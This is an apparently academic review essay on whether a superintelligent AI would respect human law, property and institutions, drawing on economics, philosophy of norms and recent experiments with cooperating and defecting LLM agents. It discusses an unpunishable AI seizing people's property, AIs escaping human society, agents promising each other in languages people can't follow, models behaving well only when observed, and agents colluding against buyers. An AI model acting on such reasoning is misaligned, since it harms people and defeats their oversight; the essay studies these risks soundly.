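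An AI too powerful for any court to control might still leave people some of what they produce. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026; first posted November 2025) imagines an AI that doesn't care about people and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. As long as governments can punish theft severely enough and find it worthwhile to do so, the AI buys the zinc. The paper then removes people's protections one at a time.

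Suppose first that the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals. If it takes everything, people move some of their mines to a rival's territory, so it gets less in later years. It could instead take a smaller amount each year and give people no reason to leave. Let *S* be what it gets in the first year by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets every year by taking less. Let δ (delta) be the value it now puts on a tonne of zinc due next year, compared with a tonne today. It does best to hold back if

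δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* is 100 tonnes, *s* is 20 and *T* is 40, the AI holds back when δ is at least 0.75. This protection works only if people can reach a rival that takes less. It disappears if the rulers agree not to compete for people or stop people from crossing the border.

A single lasting ruler faces the same calculation for a different reason. If it seized everything, people would produce less afterwards, as they would under a king who seized the whole harvest. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson.

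In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no interest in people's future. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has dug, so it has to pay in advance if it wants more. If the zinc would be worth 50 to the AI on delivery and its next-best project is worth 40 now, it will pay as long as it values a later gain at least 80 percent as much as an immediate one. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's study of people who traded on credit with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

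An AI strong enough to collect a debt could presumably also force people to dig. Thompson responds to the worry about slavery by arguing that a patient owner would feed and educate its slaves if that raised their output. This may be right, but the AI's self-interest would then protect people's health and not their property. In all these cases except the last, people also get nothing in return for what the AI takes.

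Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. The paper therefore warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful one more predatory. But a long life may not be enough to make an AI patient. If the AI can double its machinery every year, a tonne of zinc today is worth two tonnes next year, so its discount factor δ is only 0.5. It would then take everything at once, even if it expected to live forever and cared equally about every year of its life.

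The result depends most of all on people producing something that the AI can't get as easily without them. In the example, its takings fell to 20 tonnes when people stopped working. If its own machines could run the mines and bring in 60 tonnes a year, the AI would hold back only if δ were at least 1.5, which is impossible for an agent that prefers to get its zinc sooner. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. People might pay it to stop, as Coase's farmer pays the rancher, but it is hard to see what they could offer an agent that needs nothing they have.

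### Earning less than it costs to live

Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, expects human work to keep its value because of comparative advantage. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own tax return would take her half an hour and cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty would need an hour but charges only $300, so Alice hires her. In the same way, an AI that was better than people at everything might still pay them to look after its computers so that it could do work it valued more.

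An AI can copy itself, so it wouldn't be short of time as Alice is, but it might be short of chips. If so, the most it would pay for a day of human work is the value of the chip time it would otherwise use for the same job. The figures below are invented.

| Value of an hour of chip time | Chip time the AI needs for the job | Most it would pay for the day | Person's living costs for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
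| $1,000 | 1 hour | $1,000 | $20 |
| $2 | 1 hour | $2 | $20 |
| $1,000 | 10 seconds | $2.78 | $20 |
| $1,000 | 1 hour | $1,000 | $1,500 |

In the first row, people could become rich by looking after computers. In the second, chips are plentiful. If the AI pays a worker $1.50, it saves 50 cents and the worker earns $1.50 they wouldn't otherwise have. Both gain, as the theory of comparative advantage predicts, but the worker still can't afford to eat. The third row has the same result because the AI has become much better at the job. In the last row, AIs have bid up the price of land and energy so far that even an excellent wage doesn't cover food and heating.

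Working horses had a comparative advantage too. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do some jobs, but fewer and fewer of those jobs earned enough to cover their feed. Unlike horses, people can own things, so they could live on rent or dividends when their wages fell too low. Their survival would then depend on their property, and comparative advantage gives an AI little reason to respect property rights.

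Suppose a person lives on a small solar farm that produces 20 units of energy a day, all of which they need. An AI would use 5 units a day to do a certain job, and the person will do it in exchange for 3. Trading would save the AI 2 units a day, while seizing the farm would gain it 20. The AI would therefore gain more from theft than from trade, even though trade benefits both sides, unless seizing and holding the farm used the equivalent of at least 18 units a day.

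Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails if AIs are short of the same energy that people need to live. They hope that a very capable AI would end this shortage by inventing fusion power, after which chips might be the bottleneck. But the AI might then end the chip shortage too. Whether people can earn a living depends on which things remain scarce, and greater intelligence could change that in ways that help or hurt them.

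*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models an economy of people, ordinary AI agents and much more powerful ones. When the gap in power is large enough, the people and the ordinary agents buy nothing from the powerful agents in any equilibrium, and so gain nothing from them. If this holds outside the model, people would never get the vaccines and scientific advances that Salib and Goldstein expect them to buy through trade.

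### When stronger newcomers arrived

People who expect superintelligence to disregard human institutions often point to colonial conquest. Australia is the most direct evidence against Hanson. British settlers relied on courts and land titles in dealing with one another. But British law treated the continent as if nobody had owned it before, and Australia's High Court did not recognise Aboriginal title to land until 1992. For two centuries, denying Aboriginal people's property rights did not make the settlers' own titles noticeably less secure.

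Conquerors elsewhere kept many local institutions and put themselves in charge of them. William I of England kept the shire courts and the land tax after 1066, but within twenty years English landowners held only about a twentieth of the land. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 men captured the Inca emperor, and Spanish officials later used the Inca system of compulsory labour to staff their silver mines. The East India Company acquired the right to tax Bengal in 1765, when the Mughal emperor, whose army it had just helped to defeat, formally granted it. These institutions outlived the conquests but did little to protect the people who had relied on them.

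Portugal fits Hanson's argument better, because confiscation there spread distrust well beyond its victims. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and seized all their assets. Foreigners who had lent to a merchant couldn't recover the money once he was in prison, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. The Inquisition continued anyway, because the Church gained from it and the king could do little to stop it.

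These cases are a rough guide at best. Disease and civil war greatly helped Pizarro, and people who argue that the strong crush the weak tend to choose examples in which they did. The conquerors were also human, and needed food, servants and local allies. Broadly, they kept more of the existing order where they depended on local people's work, as in Peru and Bengal, and less where they mainly wanted land, as in much of Australia. This fits Thompson's theory, and suggests that existing institutions would give less protection to people whose work a superintelligence doesn't need.

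### Subjects, users and makers of law

An AI that could help write human law might not have to overthrow it. Kolt distinguishes three roles that AI agents may play in the legal system. First, they will be subjects of law in practice, because their actions can break it even if no court can try them. An agent that gathers market data for a new company may violate a website's terms, and another may mislead investors. Second, agents will be users of law, and will have reason to sue if a supplier takes their money and sends no data. Third, they will make and enforce law. In 2023, a city council in Brazil passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written, and some American judges have used AI to research and draft their opinions.

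Superintelligent agents would be hard to punish under the law. Their owners might not want to build in penalties that could cost the owners money, and nobody might be able to switch the agents off. Fines might also fail to deter a mind with motives very different from ours. For this reason, Kolt draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a healthy legal system accept the rules as standards for judging their own and other people's conduct, and don't obey only out of fear of punishment. An AI that accepted the law in this way would obey it even when nobody could force it to.

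If people can't punish an agent, it will reliably respect the law only if that respect is one of its values. Developers don't know how to build such an agent reliably, or how to tell it apart from one that only behaves well under observation. Hanson recommended law partly because it would let people live beside minds whose values they didn't share. That advantage largely disappears if agents are strong enough to ignore the police, because people would again have to check the agents' values, which is the difficulty Grace raised.

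AIs that make law could have conflicts of interest. An AI that trades in cryptocurrency, for example, might draft lenient rules for it. Kolt points out that AI already helps write its own rules. Anthropic publishes a constitution to guide the behaviour of its Claude models and credits several of them among the authors, though the company invited them to contribute. More capable AI lawmakers might also change rules faster than people could read them, or demand precautions that no human could take, leaving people struggling to live under laws made by AIs.

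Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026). They argue that markets and democracy will remain the best way to run a civilisation, even one that fills much of the universe with people and AIs. They think that people who predict disaster from AI are making the same mistake as Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in early industrial capitalism but failed to foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states and laws against monopoly.

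One of Goldstein and Salib's arguments is that leaders who need many supporters to stay in power have reason to provide goods that everyone can share. A leader with $1 billion to spend could give $1 million each to 1,000 supporters, if that many were enough. If the leader needs 100 million voters, each would get only $10, so it is cheaper to win them over with shared goods such as clean air or medical research. Goldstein and Salib see no reason why this should change when electorates become far larger.

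But the shared benefits a leader provides depend on who the voters are. If AI voters outnumber people a thousand to one, a leader can win without any human votes, and most voters might want air without oxygen. Goldstein and Salib recognise that AI voters who can easily copy themselves could break the system, and they call for new institutions to prevent this. Denying AIs the vote would protect people only while AIs had no other way to change the law.

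Goldstein and Salib also draw on a theory of why the rich gave the poor the vote. Elites who feared revolution could promise to tax themselves more, but the poor had no reason to believe the promise would outlast the danger, so the elites made it credible by extending the vote. Goldstein and Salib suggest that governments may have more to fear in future, because cheap, powerful weapons could spread to ordinary citizens and AI agents might demand a share of the wealth. However, the Industrial Revolution is weaker evidence than it looks, because factory owners needed workers. If AI ended that need, people would lose their bargaining power, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, and democracy would have to adapt without it.

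### How long can institutions slow AI down?

Human law might hold AI back long before any AI is strong enough to ignore the law. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence.

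Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave intelligence a larger role in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei also expected laws, habits and slow experiments to limit what AI could do at first, but thought AI would find more and more ways around these limits over time, even if some never disappeared. The essay suggested that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

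The two sides differ mainly over how much of the delay a smarter mind can remove. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and six to test and approve. If AI cuts the discovery time to zero, the drug still takes six years, so the whole process is less than twice as fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have this kind of limit in mind. But a better drug may need a smaller trial. Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to detect it to about a quarter, so AI could shorten the testing without breaking or changing any rule.

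Some delays would remain. Nobody can observe the effects of taking a pill for five years in less than five years, though a good enough model of the body might persuade a regulator to accept less evidence. Other delays exist because a person has to read the application and sign it. A law-abiding company can't avoid this step by being clever, but it can move to a country with a faster regulator or lobby to change the procedure. The regulator may also want to move faster, since patients are waiting. If it lets AI systems assess and approve applications, most of the delay will disappear lawfully, and people will have less time to object.

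## Can a mind stand outside social rules altogether?

People could make and take drugs without rules about drug approval. But some philosophers think nobody could own anything, make a promise or even hold a belief without shared rules, so a mind outside every institution would be impossible. If they are right, this would rule out immunity, and perhaps solitude too, because something that had always been alone would not be a mind.

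### Rules that create what they govern

The American philosopher John Searle distinguishes regulative rules from constitutive ones. A regulative rule governs an activity that can exist without it, as people could drive before there were rules about which side of the road to use. A constitutive rule creates the activity it governs. Without the rules of chess, two people can move pieces around a board, but neither can give checkmate.

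Searle thinks institutions depend on constitutive rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper from a certain printing office counts as a dollar in the United States, and whoever wins a certain kind of vote counts as president. Unlike a screwdriver, a banknote works only because people collectively accept it as money. This status brings rights and duties, such as a debtor's right to pay with the note. Acceptance does not require approval, since people who loathe a president still recognise who holds the office.

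A superintelligence could seize every banknote in the world and find them worthless because everyone else had stopped accepting them. It could lock up the president and sign papers in her place, but it would hold the office only if enough others treated it as president. It might win their acceptance by threats or persuasion, but it would then be using the institution. However, none of this gives it a reason to want money or an office, and if it wants neither, the need for others' acceptance doesn't confine it.

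Hindriks and Guala doubt that constitutive rules are a separate kind of rule. Suppose that land counts as the property of whoever settles it first, and that people must keep off one another's property. Together, these amount to a regulative rule that people must keep off land somebody else settled first. If this is right, a mind couldn't escape property by lacking the concept, because its neighbours could still chase it off land they settled first.

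Searle regards language as the most basic institution. He argues that a society could have language without money or government, but not the other way round. So even if thinking requires language, it doesn't follow that thinking requires money or government.

### Seeming right and being right

Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, which he called language games. He imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation returns. The diarist can only go by the impression that today's sensation is the same as last week's, so whatever seems right is right. Wittgenstein concluded that the diarist has no standard of correctness and so isn't following a rule.

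Saul Kripke made a similar point with arithmetic. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Your past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Now somebody asks you for 68 plus 57. Your past answers can't show whether you meant addition, which gives 125, or quaddition, which gives 5. Nor can the answers you would be inclined to give, because people who mean addition sometimes get sums wrong. A superintelligence would have done far more sums, but the same puzzle would arise with larger numbers. One popular solution is that other people supply the standard, by accepting 125 and correcting 5.

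Robert Brandom built a theory of thought on this idea. Roden's *On Reason and Spectral Machines* explains the theory before arguing against it. For Brandom, to claim something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge. If you say that a ball is red, you are also committed to its being coloured, and you can't consistently call it green. A parrot may squawk "red" whenever it sees something red, but it takes on no commitments, so it makes no claim.

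Brandom describes conversation as keeping score of what each speaker is committed and entitled to say. Suppose you see Spider-Man climbing a building but don't know that he is Peter Parker. You are entitled to say that Spider-Man is climbing, but not that Peter Parker is. A friend who knows his identity will take your remark to be about Peter Parker. On this view, what you have said depends partly on how other people keep score, so no one can be a speaker entirely alone.

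Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that language models produce sentences, but people decide whether those sentences are correct and take responsibility for using them. To make a claim, a speaker needs a position among others who can challenge and sanction the speaker. Fenoglio treats this position as a social standing rather than an ability, so making a model more capable could not provide it, though future institutions perhaps could.

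This makes the argument hard to refute but weakens it as an objection to escape. A superintelligence without standing might still design a vaccine or command an army of machines. Fenoglio could deny that the superintelligence had ever claimed anything, but the denial wouldn't restrain it. To show that such a mind is impossible, a critic has to argue that its abilities depend on other minds.

### An automaton that needs company

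The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani makes this stronger claim. In *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), he asks what a machine would need to think as generally as people do. *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le 2019) follows the book's main thought experiment, about a simple automaton called Kanzi. Kanzi sees something grey and fuzzy approach a black slab and hears it make a noise. It can remember what it senses and respond according to its preferences, but it can't yet distinguish how things seem from how they are.

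Kanzi then meets two automata that can already speak. Their reports sometimes contradict its impressions, and it gradually learns that there is one world that can look different to different observers. It also learns what follows from a claim. If Kanzi calls an object red and another automaton points out some blue in it, they may agree to call it purple, which leads to different conclusions than calling it red.

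Negarestani concludes that general intelligence requires a public language and a community of speakers. Moynihan (2019), in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, takes this to mean that human-level AI will probably have to arise among several agents. Negarestani rejects the idea of a lone superintelligence that pursues its goals and improves itself. He argues that a mind must understand itself to do either, and that to understand itself it must first learn to judge and be judged.

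Kanzi might discover some of its mistakes on its own. A stick in water looks bent, but Kanzi could feel that it was straight. It could walk round the slab and find that the apparent wall was only a metre wide. Negarestani might answer that noticing a surprise is different from understanding that one's belief was false. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly argued that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that beliefs can be mistaken, and that this understanding requires sharing a language with others who have beliefs. But a mind that only noticed surprises and adjusted its predictions might still do a lot of science.

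In *Reengineering Philosophy*, a conversation between Negarestani and Mackay, Negarestani adds that judgements form a web, so no program built for a single task could handle them. Today's language models aren't built for a single task, and they can easily infer that a red ball is coloured. They learned to do this mostly from text, which can't respond to them as Kanzi's companions responded to him. Negarestani could reply that the text records countless people correcting one another. That would mean a society helped form the models, but they might not need one from now on.

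Negarestani also thinks people need not fear a malevolent AI of this kind, because a machine that could reason with others could revise its aims in discussion with them. But an agent can understand a good argument against its aims and still not change them. Le explains that, on the same view of reason, a community of reasoners can replace any of its norms that aren't necessary for thought, including those of capitalism. Negarestani's theory therefore treats most particular institutions as optional, even though it implies that no mind can escape social rules altogether.

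### Taking part in institutions

Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (July 2026) extends this kind of requirement from language to institutions. The paper defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire skills in any domain, given enough time and information. It proposes 23 separate requirements, including taking part in institutions, and argues that progress on one doesn't automatically bring progress on the others.

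The argument begins with how people solve large problems together. Sailors work out a ship's position by combining their measurements using instruments, charts and set procedures. Courts do something similar over centuries, as each generation of judges reinterprets earlier decisions. A model trained on those decisions has the results of this process, but it has never made a decision that another judge then had to follow or distinguish from a new case. Bakshi argues that to take part, an agent would have to reason about eight features that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought law must have. For example, rules must be public, clear and possible to obey, and officials must apply them as announced.

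This argument would exclude a superintelligence that worked entirely alone, however good it was at physics. It would also exclude a system that people used only as a tool, even if that system had read every law ever written. The argument needn't exclude a society of AIs with its own courts. Bakshi also doesn't claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible.

The definition doesn't fit well with the requirement to take part, because it covers what an agent can learn rather than what it does. A judge stranded alone on an island can no longer decide cases, but she is no less intelligent and could return to work if rescued. The paper suggests measuring institutional ability by how well AI systems coordinate with one another, but a clever outsider might also do well on such a test.

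Bakshi also cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes small, isolated populations that lost technologies their ancestors had used. People depend on others to preserve skills because they die and their children copy those skills imperfectly. A mind that lived indefinitely and kept exact records would depend much less on a society to preserve what it knew. The paper acknowledges that humans are the only example of general intelligence available to study. It leaves open whether the evidence shows that a single system couldn't be generally intelligent or only that such a system would lack something.

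### Going feral

The philosopher David Roden has argued that there could be minds with no place in human society. In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), he calls the worldwide network of people, languages, laws, cities and machines the "Wide Human". The network includes anything that both depends on it to keep functioning and contributes to it, such as pets, phones and toothbrushes.

Posthumans, in Roden's sense, descend from this network but no longer belong to it. They might be altered people, software copies of brains, or machines with no biological ancestors. They count as posthuman because technical changes have enabled them, or an ancestor, to function and reproduce outside the network, much as a domestic animal can go feral. Roden noted in 2013 that AI didn't qualify, because people had to build, maintain and power it, and they still have to.

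Great intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for disconnection. A superintelligence that relied on human workers to make its chips would still be part of the Wide Human. A much less intelligent machine could leave if it could mine its own materials and build its own replacements, though Roden thinks a being less capable than people is unlikely to manage this.

Disconnection might happen gradually. Roden imagines descendants who share thoughts directly, in a form other than sentences. They and we might be unable to take part in each other's societies, though some of them might still manage a little conversation with people.

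Followers of Brandom would deny that creatures without language could be full agents. Roden replies that Brandom can't explain how the first norms arose. Brandom starts with creatures that can't yet speak but reward or punish one another's behaviour. A doorkeeper who opens the door only to ticket holders, for example, treats a ticket as giving a right to enter. But this behaviour fits many rules, just as your sums fit both addition and quaddition. The rule might be to admit only ticket holders born within five miles, or to admit nobody, in which case the doorkeeper keeps making mistakes. If we say the doorkeeper has the right rule in mind, we assume the kind of thought that Brandom set out to explain.

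This is a good objection because it shows that adding more people doesn't by itself solve Kripke's puzzle. It removes a reason for thinking that every agent must belong to a community, but it doesn't show that an agent could exist outside all communities.

Roden's most extreme candidate is a "hyperplastic" agent, which can alter its own structure in arbitrarily fine detail without losing its ability to act or to alter itself further. Roden argues that describing such an agent in terms of beliefs and desires would be useless, because they wouldn't help it predict the effects of its next change. Presumably nobody could hold it to a promise. Nobody knows whether an agent like this could exist. If it had rivals, it might have reason to give up some of its freedom to change itself, since Dai expects agents with stable values to cooperate more easily.

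Disconnection takes a mind out of human institutions, but it need not free that mind from institutions altogether. In one of Roden's examples, Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, software agents have left the human economy and trade in their own. Their system, called Economics 2.0, matches supply and demand too quickly for any human mind to follow.

### Where norms came from and where they are needed

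Language models learned nearly everything they know from human writing, but this does not mean that they, or any superintelligence descended from them, must always remain part of human society. A mind can need a society to form it without needing one to keep it going. Most people take in their institutions along with their first language, as Berger and Luckmann describe, and can still speak that language after they leave the society where they learned it.

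Tuone Udaina was the last speaker of Dalmatian, a language related to Italian. When the linguist Matteo Bartoli interviewed him in 1897, Udaina hadn't spoken it for nearly twenty years, and nobody was left to correct him. Bartoli still collected about 2,800 words. It would be strange to say that these words lost their meaning when the second-last speaker died. A defender of Wittgenstein could say that the dead speakers still set the standard for Udaina's words, but that would mean the other members of the society a speaker needs can all be dead.

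Anagnou and Salge define a norm as a regularity that members of a group maintain by rewarding or punishing one another, and that could have turned out differently in a similar group. Animals in a dry region that all drink at the only pool are not following a norm. To test whether a group is still maintaining a norm, Anagnou and Salge propose removing the members' means of rewarding and punishing one another. If the behaviour stops, the members were still maintaining it. If it continues, it may be a habit left over from when they did.

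Language models may follow social rules that were enforced on the people who wrote their training text, rather than on the models themselves. For example, a model might apologise for a mistake even if nobody could punish it for not apologising. If the model could edit itself safely, it might remove this habit, and the habit's origin in human text would not prevent that. The model would still need electricity and working chips, but it might one day meet these practical needs without people.

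### Could a mind be its own company?

Udaina shows that one person can retain an old language without other speakers. Inventing a new one is harder, because a solitary mind that coins a word has nobody to correct it if it later misuses the word. Its past self might help by leaving a written definition to compare later use with. But the mind would have to interpret the definition, and its past self couldn't object if it got this wrong. Anagnou and Salge require that the members of a group be able to affect one another, so a mind and its past selves wouldn't qualify. The mind could set up a program to check its usage, but it could also delete the program.

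Copies of a mind are more promising as a check because they exist at the same time. Wittgenstein joked about someone who buys several copies of the same newspaper to make sure a story is true. Identical copies of a mind would be equally useless as a check, because they would share their mistakes. In Brandom's terms, they would also have little reason to keep separate scores. This changes once they learn different things. If one copy has found out who Spider-Man is and another hasn't, they can correct each other.

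In 2017 DeepMind trained a program, AlphaZero, that beat the best existing chess program. It learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. But people supplied the rules, and AlphaZero couldn't break or change them. For copies to have norms of their own, each would need to care about something that the others could give or take away. For example, two copies might depend on each other's measurements, and each might stop sharing its measurements if the other kept mislabelling the ones it sent. That would meet the conditions set by Anagnou and Salge, with no humans involved.

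Even if thinking requires a community, that community could consist of copies of one mind. The argument from language shows at most that a thinker needs, at some time, others who can correct it. Those others don't have to be human or have property or courts. A burglar has to use words correctly to tell an accomplice where the safe is, but following the rules of English doesn't stop either of them from breaking the law.

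People would also have to understand superintelligent agents to correct them. Kanzi's companions could correct him because they could see what he saw and follow what he was saying. If superintelligent agents came to share a language that no human could follow, they could still hold one another to their promises, but people wouldn't know what had been promised or whether it concerned them.

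## What have groups of AI agents done so far?

Researchers can watch groups of AI agents trade, vote and break rules, because today's agents mostly talk to one another in English. Superintelligent agents might one day make promises in a language that people couldn't follow. The language models behind today's agents are well short of superintelligence and learned from human text, but researchers can still use them to test some common beliefs about intelligence and institutions, such as the belief that smarter agents cooperate more easily.

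### Paying into a common pool

In a 2006 experiment by the economist Özgür Gürerk and two colleagues, people could choose whether to join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another. Many avoided it at first, but nearly all had joined by the end. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues ran a similar game with seven copies of one language model. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool. The pool then grew by a factor of 1.6, and the members shared it equally, whatever they had put in.

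Suppose all seven agents are in one group. If each contributes all 20 of its tokens, the pool grows from 140 to 224 and each agent receives 32. If one agent keeps its tokens, the pool grows from 120 to 192 and each agent receives about 27.4, which leaves the free-rider with about 47.4. Every agent therefore gains by contributing nothing, but if they all do so, each has only 20.

In the group with sanctions, each member also got 20 tokens for rewarding and punishing others. Each token spent could either give another member one token or take away three. If each of the six contributors spent one token on punishing the free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18 tokens and have 29.4, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing. But each of the six would save a token by leaving the punishment to the others.

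| Players | Average contribution | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Copies of o1-mini often wrote that they would earn the most by contributing nothing, although the instructions only described the rules and didn't set a goal such as earning as much as possible. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the numbers or presented the game as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still mostly cooperated and o1-mini still mostly didn't.

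The Llama agents contributed as much as people but rarely punished anyone. They had no free-riders, so the experiment doesn't show whether their rewards would have stopped one. All the o3-mini agents joined the group with sanctions but contributed only about half their tokens, so agents can choose an institution without making it work well.

### Cooperation in newer models

These models are now old, and reasoning doesn't consistently weaken cooperation in newer ones. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time. People cooperate about 37 percent of the time when they play only one round.

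A model's cooperation was easier to predict from its developer than from its size or reasoning ability. Over four generations of models, cooperation fell from 50 percent to 1.5 percent among OpenAI's smallest models and rose from 8 percent to 57 percent among Google's fast models. The 25 models tested were much more alike in games where they only had to coordinate. Finding a shared convention seems to depend on skills all the models have, while giving up a gain to benefit someone else depends more on how a company trained them.

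The last round is especially revealing because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also found that recent reasoning models behaved very differently from one another at the end of a 20-round game. These models nearly always cooperated in a control game where cooperating was best for each player and for the pair, so they could tell whether the players' interests conflicted. An agent that plays like Gemini 3 Pro understands the game very well, which is why its partners need some way to enforce a deal in the last round.

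In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, nearly all the recent models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) defected. They switched to cooperating when told that the other player was similar enough to them, usually once the similarity score reached 60 to 80 percent. Tennenholtz's programs behave similarly, cooperating with exact copies of themselves. But some models also cooperated when told only that a score existed and was unavailable, so they may have taken the mention of similarity as a hint to cooperate. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players.

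### When helping costs nothing

A selfish agent has a good reason to defect in the prisoner's dilemma. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested AI agents in a setting without that reason. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of them held by other agents. Sending information was free, and every agent was told to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for information, always answering requests and immediately handing in finished work. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 79 percent of that, o3-mini 50 percent and the more capable o3 only 17 percent.

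Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and the agents only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 percent. Its main problem was not sharing. But o3-mini dropped from 50 percent to 17 percent when its requests became automatic, so the automation must have changed how some agents behaved.

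Ability didn't predict success across the eight models, although eight is too few to rule out a modest link. Agents that withheld information did much better when they received a small bonus for each piece they sent, so even a minor institution like this could make up for a lack of willingness to help. More reasoning ability probably would not have, because these agents already knew what the group needed.

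### The trouble with a perfect record

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested whether a longer memory helps AI agents trust each other, since trust between strangers usually grows as they learn how the other behaves. They used seven models and four games of up to 500 rounds. The agents knew that after each round there was a 99 percent chance of another.

In a prisoner's dilemma where each agent gets 2 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 3 for exploiting a cooperator, an agent gains 1 point by defecting now. If its partner then never cooperates again, the agent loses 1 point in each of the 99 later rounds it can expect. A far-sighted agent should therefore cooperate with such a partner.

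Agents tended to defect when they remembered nothing and often cooperated when they remembered a few rounds. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as memory grew. For example, copies of GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 percent of the time when they could see the last two rounds, but only 21 percent when they could see the last 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more throughout.

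An occasional defection provoked retaliation, and the agents could see the record of both for a long time. When Liu and colleagues replaced that record with an invented one of the same length, showing only cooperation, much of the cooperation returned. Having agents answer without reasoning first also often reduced the decline in cooperation. Training one small model on examples of forward-looking reasoning helped a great deal, but 98 percent of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate.

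People forget many old wrongs, and the law sets others aside through bankruptcy and time limits on lawsuits. Agents that keep perfect records might benefit more from such rules than people do. A wiser agent could decide to forgive without a rule, but it would still have to convince its partner that it had forgiven them.

### Making laws for a shrinking lake

Agents may do better under rules they can change themselves. In Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a lake for up to twelve rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round. The fish left after each round's catch double, up to the lake's capacity. If the capacity is 100, the agents can catch 50 units every round, more than the 35 they need. If the capacity shrinks to 56, they can catch only 28, enough for four of them.

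The agents could propose laws in the form of short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. Eight models played five games each under every set of conditions. When fish were plentiful, 30 of 40 communities with lawmaking lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving, compared with 21 of 40 without it. This difference could be due to chance, given how many comparisons Rehm made. In the lake that shrank to 56, one community with lawmaking lasted that long without anyone starving, and none did without it.

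The agents thought of laws that could have saved the group but wouldn't pass them. They often proposed exiling a member, and a community that did so could still count as a success if no one starved. When the preview of a law named the agent it would remove, the law passed only 1.6 percent of the time. Rehm then put one law to the vote in different forms. It passed 8 percent of the time when it would remove a named agent at once, and 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. A gap remained even when voters saw the full program, although most of them described the removal correctly.

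Longer reasoning raised the number of communities that succeeded in the shrinking lake to 11 of 40, and all 11 reduced their membership. Starting with a treasury of 100 units also led to 11 successes, but in ten of these all five agents stayed. At its smallest, the lake falls seven units short each round, so 100 units could cover the gap for all twelve rounds. The other 29 communities failed even with the treasury, since they still had to limit their catch and pass a law to share it out.

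Letting one agent make laws without a vote led to six successes. This dictator could exile anyone without the others' agreement, but that didn't give it good judgement about what to do or when. Reasoning helped these agents accept a harsh rule, while the treasury made the rule unnecessary by easing the scarcity that had led to it.

### Sellers who cooperate too well

Cooperation among agents can harm everyone else. Suppose two sellers both serve two towns, production costs nothing, and the price in each town is $12 minus $1 for each unit on sale. If they compete, each sells four units in each town at $4 and earns $32 in total. If they agree to take one town each, each sells six units at $6 and earns $36, while buyers pay 50% more per unit. Either seller could earn another $9 by secretly offering three units in the other's town, so the agreement lasts only if the sellers expect to deal with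 each other again.

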